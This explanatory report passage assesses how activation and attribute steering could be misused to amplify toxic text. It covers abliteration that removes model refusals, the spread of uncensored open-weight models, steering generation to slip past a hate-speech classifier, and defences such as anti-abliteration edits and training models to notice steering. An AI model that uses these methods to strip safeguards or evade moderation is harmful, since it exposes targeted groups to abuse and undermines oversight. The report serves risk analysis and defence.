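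The argument doesn't cover instruction-trained models, which refuse more often, so an abuser would gain more from steering them. Users of an open-weight model of this kind have all the access that TIDE needs. Saglam and Kalogerias mention jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) as another possible misuse, and say they found no straightforward way to adapt TIDE to induce such behaviour reliably. But they tested only pretrained models, so it is unknown how well a reversed TIDE would work on an instruction-trained one.

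### What steering adds for an abuser

Someone who wants abusive text has several other options. The table compares them with reversed steering.

| Option | Access | Data | Cost | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a commercial assistant | An account | None | Very low | Fluent, but the model may refuse |
| Prompting a raw open-weight model | A download | None, or a few examples | Running the model | Fluent in short passages |
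| Using an "uncensored" model | A download or a subscription | None | Low | Fluent, with some refusals |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Often hundreds of examples or more | Minutes for a small model | Depends on the examples |
| Reversed steering | Logits, activations or embeddings | Often dozens to hundreds of examples | Low, plus time for tuning | Often repetitive or incoherent at high strength |

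Reversed steering looks like the worst choice for most purposes. It needs more access than prompting and more skill than downloading a model, and the text is often worse. Researchers who set out to produce hateful text at scale have mostly used other methods. For example, Hartvigsen and colleagues generated about 95% of ToxiGen's statements by prompting GPT-3 with a few examples.

Fine-tuning is a strong alternative to steering for misuse because it can weaken safety training even when nobody intends it to. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 32B to report when someone was steering it. Half of the training data was ordinary instructions. Without any steering, the trained model complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before the training.

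DExperts also depends on fine-tuning, since its anti-expert is a model fine-tuned to write toxic text. Reversing DExperts would let an abuser use that small model to steer a much larger and more fluent one, which the abuser may be unable to fine-tune. This is an advantage for the abuser, though it matters less when fluent uncensored models are free.

Steering may have a clearer advantage in getting abuse past a moderation filter. When Hartvigsen and colleagues steered GPT-3 against the HateBERT classifier, it missed more than twice the share of toxic statements. Someone without steering could generate more statements and discard the ones the classifier catches. At the rates they measured, each undetected statement would take an average of 3.7 attempts without steering and 1.7 with it. Steering therefore roughly halves the number of attempts, a modest gain when each one takes almost no effort.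 The steered and unsteered statements came from unmatched prompts, so the true advantage could be larger or smaller.

### The case of uncensored models

The misuse concern has proved most relevant to refusals. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a direction in a model's activations could determine whether it refused a request. Developers now use this finding to edit models so that they rarely refuse, a technique known as abliteration. It permanently changes the model's parameters, so it isn't attribute steering in the strict sense, but it comes from the same research on activation directions. An abliterated model mostly stops refusing, so a plain prompt is enough to get toxic text from it, even though the edit doesn't push its text toward toxicity.

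For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, and found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. These included models that developers had abliterated, fine-tuned or altered in other ways. The company also found 8,164 compressed copies, many of which can run on ordinary computers.

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how transformers work. Then a developer released a tool that does it with one command. The number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people or groups producing them from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

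This weakens the argument in *Quark*. Malicious actors could already uncensor models before the tool existed, but there were almost four times as many uncensored models after the tool made it easier. The same could happen with toxicity steering if someone released a tool that was as easy to use.

However, more models don't necessarily mean more harm. 10a Labs also counted applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models. The number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began months before the one-command tool appeared and coincided with the growth of a service that makes models easy to install. Easy installation seems to have mattered more to people building applications than the number of models.

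10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The kinds it names include chatbots, cybersecurity tools and sexual role-play, but not harassment or hate speech. Some could still be used for harassment or hate speech, since a general chatbot can write either if a user asks.

These figures are rough. A single language model did the sorting, and 10a Labs didn't check its accuracy against human judgements. For 21% of the original models, the description didn't indicate how the developer had removed the safeguards, so the share that depends on activation research is uncertain. Uncensored models also don't always comply with unsafe requests; in an earlier study cited by 10a Labs, they complied with 74.1%.

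Researchers and developers disagree about whether this is a bad outcome. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the one-command tool, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, feels "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, points out that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different.

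### Who has the access

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use every method in the earlier sections, often on modest hardware. About 41% of the uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs counted have 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. Steering experiments often use models of this size too.

Customers of a commercial service have much less access to the model. Liu and colleagues could steer GPT-3 in 2021 because OpenAI's interface returned token probabilities. If a service returns only text, customers can't use GeDi, RAD, DExperts or activation steering on its models. Abusers who can't steer a commercial model can still try to use prompts to get harmful text from it, or switch to an open model.

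People who switch from closed to open-weight models give up less capability than they used to. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its capability gap with the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed ones by about three months.

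The gap hardly matters for simple abuse, since GPT-2 could already write insults in 2019. It matters more for harassment that requires skill, such as keeping up a long conversation or writing convincingly in a language the abuser doesn't speak.

### Documented misuse

As of December 2026, no public report appears to describe a harassment or hate campaign that used attribute steering. *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the closest documented case, which is quite different. In late September, a GitHub user published a project that let visitors talk to small open models while a steering signal pushed the models toward language about pain. The user took the signal from a study of how models represent harm to themselves. Cameron Berg, who co-wrote the study, condemned the project as "gratuitously cruel".

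The project dates from the same month as the study and shows that outsiders can quickly reuse a published steering signal for a purpose its creators reject, though it didn't target any group of people.

Reports of AI-assisted hate mostly describe simpler methods or don't identify the method:

- CyberWell (2026) collected 307 AI-generated posts from social media that it had confirmed to be antisemitic.
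- Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) documents anti-Muslim hate made of images, which text steering can't produce.
- GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a user of the forum 4chan explaining how to fine-tune a model without ethical restrictions.
- CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cites a 2024 *Wired* article about chatbots on the social network Gab that "have been instructed to deny the Holocaust", which suggests prompting.

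Prompting a model may often be enough to misuse it. *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (Swindle, 2025) reports that the Anti-Defamation League tested 17 models and concluded that open-source ones have inadequate guardrails against antisemitic and dangerous content. An extremist who can get such content by asking a model for it has little reason to learn to steer its activations.

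The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that nobody has misused steering. A hateful post looks the same whether its author prompted a model, fine-tuned it or steered it. Investigators usually see only the post, and providers have no records of a model run on a private computer.

A made-up calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that at least one campaign has used steering. If a public report would identify it only 5% of the time, the absence of reports lowers that chance to

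0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 0.29

If reports identified it 80% of the time, the chance would fall to about 8%. The real detection rate is probably much closer to the first case. The better reason to think misuse is rare is that easier methods work.

That could change if cybercriminals start selling steered models, because extremists would then not need to understand the technique. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that cybercriminals are behind the most sophisticated and scalable harms involving AI, while extremists use it for purposes such as propaganda and translation, and that the boundary between the two groups is eroding. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that cybercriminals already sell subscriptions to an AI service that can generate malware.

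### Restricting access and release

Commercial providers can withhold activations and limit the token probabilities they return. Limiting probabilities makes it harder to amplify toxicity, because users steering through the service can only re-rank the tokens it returns. If a well-trained assistant gives an insult a 0.01% chance, the insult will rarely be among the top few tokens. A provider could therefore return a handful of probabilities without giving abusers much help. These restrictions also limit access for outside researchers and developers who want to reduce toxicity.

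*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that generate text by filling in blanks, recommends access controls and monitoring for any use of its method outside research. These measures are sensible for a company that lets customers steer its models, but they can't restrict someone who has downloaded a model.

Staged release means giving a model or tool to a small group first and widening access if tests go well. This makes sense for the parameters of a powerful model, because nobody can reliably recall them later. It makes less sense for steering vectors. Withholding one gains little time, because anyone with an open-weight model and a few hundred examples can compute another. Lyu and colleagues withheld theirs from the public release of ConVAWG, and *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers only a random subset of tokens, leaves out sample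 outputs with slurs against particular groups. Both precautions are reasonable and do little to hinder research.

Removing models after release also works badly. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, and other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it isn't clear how this applies to a model that only lacks safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or similar. In early October it removed one that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but other models by the same person stayed up.

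The copying is more concentrated than the production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so action against a few large distributors would affect more of the supply than action against the many producers. But other distributors might take their place, and copies already downloaded would remain.

### Making models harder to alter

Developers can also try to protect the model itself. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) describes Decoy Direction Optimization, a defence from Carnegie Mellon University that edits a finished model's parameters. With this defence, the success rate of a standard method for removing refusals fell from 85% to 1.8% on Llama 3 and stayed below 10% on six model families. The automated one-command tool's success rate fell from 88.7% to 18%.

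An 18% success rate would make casual uncensoring much less reliable. But the defence can't protect models that people have already downloaded. It also targets the removal of refusals, so it doesn't address the amplification of toxicity in a raw completion model, which has no refusals to remove.

Testing helps with a different problem, which is that some vectors look harmless but weaken a model's refusals. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), attacks that adapt to the model succeeded up to 99% of the time when such a vector was in place. The paper recommends having testers attack the steered system. A company that tests only the unsteered model could miss a weakness that its own steering creates. But this testing guards only against accidents, since someone who deliberately steers a model toward abuse won't test it for safety.

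### Training models to notice steering

A model that could tell when someone was steering it might report the interference or resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this in November 2025. They treat steering as a signal hidden in the ordinary variation of a model's activations. In their simplified model, how easily the signal stands out depends on

SNR = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, v is the steering vector, α is the control strength and Σ describes how activations normally vary. If v has length 1 and activations along it vary independently of the other directions, then α = 4 gives a ratio of 2 when the standard deviation along v is 2, and a ratio of 8 when it is 0.5. Strong steering should therefore be easiest to notice in directions where activations normally vary little.

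Researchers trained seven instruction-tuned models to detect steering, using 500 concepts, and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model detected 95.5% of steering attempts and identified the correct concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms. Before training, no model detected more than about 8%.

The detector worked only on vectors similar to those used in training. On Gemma 2 9B, it caught most vectors computed by related methods but almost none that pointed in very different directions. An abuser who knew this could choose a method whose vectors the detector misses.

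Training models to notice steering also didn't make them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often after the training. For Gemma 2 9B, the success rate of steering rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because the original models often produced gibberish under strong steering, which didn't count as a success, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer. When steering toward toxicity, fluent output would be worse than gibberish, because incoherence is one of the main limits on how far steering can amplify toxic text.

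The training also lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1%, although weakening the effect of the training by a tenth raised it to 58.0% with detection intact. Someone who controls an open-weight model can also ignore the model's warnings or use a version without the training.

Some models resist steering slightly without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic and found that it openly corrected itself and returned to the question 3.8% of the time. Smaller models did so less often. They warn that a model cannot tell harmful steering from helpful steering, so strengthening its resistance to prevent misuse could also block detoxification.

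### What the law covers

Existing law mostly deals with what people do with abusive text. Laws against threats, harassment and incitement generally apply whether the sender wrote a message by hand, prompted a chatbot or steered a model. They leave gaps because countries disagree about hate speech, with many European countries banning some forms of it while the US constitution protects much of it.

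Steering tools seem to have no specific legal status. A ban would be hard to write, since the same code can suppress or amplify toxicity. Rules could more easily target what someone distributes or advertises, such as a model marketed for harassment, but they would not cover general-purpose models without safeguards.

The latest national step in the United States was a voluntary pledge. *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed a document at the White House on September 29, 2026, agreeing that AI companies should "self-police". President Trump reportedly called it "morally binding". The pledge may influence the companies that signed it, but it places no duty on an anonymous developer who uploads an altered model.
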